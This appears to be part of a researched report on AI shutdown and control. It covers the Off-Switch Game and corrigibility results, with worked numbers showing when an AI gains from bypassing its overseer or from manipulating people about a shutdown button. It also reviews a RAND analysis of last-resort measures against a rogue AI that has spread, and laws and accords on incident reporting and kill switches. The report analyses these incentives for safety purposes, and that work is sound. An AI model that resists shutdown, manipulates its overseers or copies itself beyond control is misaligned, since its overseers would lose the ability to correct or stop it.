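All of this is easier if the system lets people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to examine when a system would do so. The system in the model can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. It aims to do what is good for the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

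Suppose the system thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. The person knows which it is.

| The system's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | +10 | 0 | **6** |

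If a person always stops an AI system's bad actions and allows its good ones, the system has nothing to gain from disabling its off switch, however confident it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that letting the person decide is strictly better for the system whenever it thinks an action could be either good or bad.

People make mistakes, though, and this matters more as the system becomes more confident. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that the action is good. Acting without asking is now worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. If the person chooses wrongly one time in five, asking is worth:

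0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4

The system now does better by bypassing the person. At the original 60 per cent, it would still ask, because asking would be worth 3.2 even with the same rate of mistakes.

A system is sometimes right to ignore its off switch. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. A superintelligent system might see most adults as similarly unfit to make that decision. Its confidence would be justified on many questions, so it would often do better by ignoring people, but it would also ignore them when it was confidently wrong.

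### A corrupted system that is sure of its goal

Suppose a thief has trained the dental agent to pass on patient records, and the agent treats each delivery as worth +10 with no doubt at all. The value of asking the clinics' manager is then:

10 × the chance that the manager allows it

Suppose an agent is certain that an action is worth 10, and it can either act or ask its manager first. If the manager would always refuse, asking is worth 0. If the manager would miss half the requests, asking is worth 5. If the manager would approve everything, asking is worth 10, the same as acting without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, a system that is certain of what a person wants has reason to defer to that person only if the person always decides correctly.

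Making the agent unsure about its goal wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the game assumes that the system is trying to serve the person with the switch. The thief's agent might be unsure only about which records the thief wanted, and the useful person to ask would be the thief. An attacker who can change a system's goals can therefore also change whose judgment it relies on.

An honest mistake by the designers can have the same effect. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a system told to maximize people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by showing that they are unhappy. The system might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and want to find out, but it would still resist being switched off while drugging them.

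Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a system more uncertain than its evidence warrants also makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They point out that the person in their model is the system's only source of information. A system with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information itself and then decide. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. In that model, when people are imperfect, a system will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

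Like the power-seeking theorems, these results describe an ideal system. Whether a real model accepts shutdown may depend more on habits it learned in training. The game is still useful for choosing which habits to train, such as asking before taking a step that can't be undone.

### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off. It must also not deceive or manipulate them, should repair a broken safety measure or at least report it, and must ensure that they can alter or switch off any new system it builds. An agent that starts a copy with no off switch and then accepts its own shutdown would fail the last condition.

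An obvious way to get the first of these is to reward the system for shutting down when somebody presses a button, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. In an example with invented numbers, a system values its normal work at 10 and expects a 50 per cent chance that somebody will press the button. It can talk people out of pressing, which lowers the chance to 10 per cent, or alarm them into pressing, which raises it to 90 per cent. Either action reduces the value of its work by 1. The table gives the average value of each option.

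| Reward for shutting down | Leave people alone | Talk them out of it | Alarm them into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9.7 | **15.3** |

If a system gets a small reward for being shut down, it manipulates people into leaving it on. If the reward is large, it tries to get shut down, and if it can't press the shutdown button itself, it might do something harmful so that people will press it. Soares and colleagues proved both results in general.

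A reward of 10, equal to the value of the work, makes the system indifferent to the button, so it has no reason to spend anything on influencing people. But it also has no reason to keep the button working or to report a fault, such as a loose wire.

None of the proposals that Soares and colleagues examined met all their conditions, and they considered the problem wide open. They also warned against building a system that has an incentive to resist correction and then blocking the ways it could resist, because a system smarter than its designers could find a way they had missed. That is a strong argument against relying on the switch alone, but a weaker one against having a switch. If training fails to produce a system that accepts correction, any barrier that holds long enough for the owner to cut the power will be useful.

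Corrigibility also helps whoever gains control of the system. A fully corrigible dental agent that lets its supplier repair it would also let a thief with the supplier's login corrupt it. Corrigibility is safest when the system can check who is giving an order and no single person can order a change alone. A false order to stop usually does less harm than a false order to change, so an owner could let many people stop a system but very few change it, unless a service such as the power grid would fail without it.

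### Last resorts against a system that has spread

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the US government might be able to take alone and at short notice against a system that has resisted attempts to stop it, spread around the world and become an imminent threat to humanity.

**An electromagnetic pulse.** The United States could explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out a pulse that causes a surge of voltage in wires and circuits. At full strength the pulse induces about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could destroy small components. But a single explosion produces a field near that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Reaching a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land would take:

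150 million × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

Buildings also weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal walls cuts it to about a tenth. Without setting off a real pulse, nobody can tell how much equipment would fail. The attack could wreck the power grids and communications people would need to fight back, while the AI might recover from shielded machines or backups. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the attack may not be viable, and that cutting power to particular data centres would probably be better wherever people could identify them.

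**Shutting down the internet.** The aim would be to stop the AI from copying itself further and to cut its copies off from one another. The government could try three methods:

- It could make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that direct traffic between networks. Most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and it would need control of nearly all of them at once.
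- It could shut down the 13 root servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organizations that run them are based in the United States, so this is more feasible. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would go on working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- It could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the cables under the sea. There are more than 1,000 such buildings, and more than 600 cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest buildings and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

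All three methods would harm hospitals, banks, traffic control, factories and the emergency response. They would also leave existing copies of the AI running, and people would have to remove those copies without using the internet to coordinate. Vermeer thinks the first two might work for a time, if the AI couldn't find other routes, but considers complete physical disconnection infeasible.

**Software to fight a rogue AI.** One kind of software, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up computing power so that the rogue AI couldn't have it. Another would be a hunter AI that finds copies of the rogue AI and deletes them. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other two measures, and less destructive, but highly speculative. The vermin would clog people's computers and would need an off switch for use after the crisis, which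 the rogue AI might find and use first. The hunter could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal its computing power, but the limits that kept the hunter under human control might also make it too weak to win.

The hunter also has the harder task, because it must delete every copy of the rogue, which survives if even one is missed. Anyone who releases a hunter has to trust that it won't be corrupted too, when trusting another AI has just gone badly wrong.

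Vermeer suggests using the measures in layers, but doubts that even this would be enough. He calls his analysis preliminary and deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres. His pessimism therefore applies to a system that has already spread everywhere, and his analysis is little guide to whether one could be stopped early. He recommends agreeing on plans with other countries and companies before a crisis, since joint local measures would probably work better than one country acting alone.

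Officials would also have to work out what they were facing. In a RAND exercise, participants played the US president's senior advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that identifying who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. In November, a US cabinet secretary's contact apparently mistook ordinary faults for the work of a superintelligence. Such a mistake would do great harm if the response were a nuclear explosion.

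### California's SB 53

Laws and commitments can help earlier, by making companies protect their models and admit when something has gone wrong. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety plan. The plan must explain how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or copying by insiders or outsiders. It must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight.

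The law doesn't require companies to meet any minimum level of protection, such as one of the RAND security levels. The duty covers weights and doesn't specifically mention poisoned training data.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the definition leaves large gaps:

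- Theft of weights, or tampering with them, counts if it results in death or injury.
- Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury.
- Harm also counts if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than 1 billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.
- Deception by a model counts without any injury, but only if the model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

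If a spy copied a company's best model, the company would therefore not have to report it under these rules unless someone was hurt or a catastrophe followed. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a duty to report it would probably depend on whether the agents' attempts to fool the scorer met the test for deception. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which leaves out one of the more worrying kinds of misuse.

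SB 53 requires a company to describe how it responds to incidents, but it doesn't require the company to be able to shut its models down, or to show that it can.

### The EU code of practice

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories promise to protect unreleased weights from theft, including by insiders and by a model that copies itself out. They must report a serious breach of this kind within five days of learning of it, even if nobody is hurt, which covers the largest gap in SB 53.

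Under the code, a developer is expected to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks become unacceptable. Withdrawing a model from sale doesn't switch it off, because the developer can still run it for research. The OpenAI model behind most of the July attack had never been on sale.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it sets out four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent board members oversee all this. The accord also commits companies to ensuring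 that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

The accord itself contained no dates. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

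- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the government has appointed no common auditor and that there is no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, even if its leaders have corrupted the model. The board committee could help if its members are willing to oppose the chief executive.

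The four commitments don't mention stolen weights, secret changes to a model or the ability to shut one down. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the controls should monitor alignment so that models don't get into systems in unexpected ways. Such monitoring could catch another attack like the one in July, but it could miss a backdoor. The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding. A company that missed a deadline would mainly risk embarrassment.

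### A bill for a required off switch

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require developers of powerful AI models to be able to slow, suspend or fully shut down their systems, and to preserve records of what went wrong. No existing rule required developers to keep a working way to intervene, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. The homeland security secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

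The power to order a gradual slowdown would suit systems that essential services depend on, because officials could use it before they were certain. It would also give one member of the government a say over whether every leading American model keeps running, so courts or Congress would need a quick way to review an order. An order to a developer affects only the machines the developer controls, so it would not have stopped the free model inside the Toronto worm.
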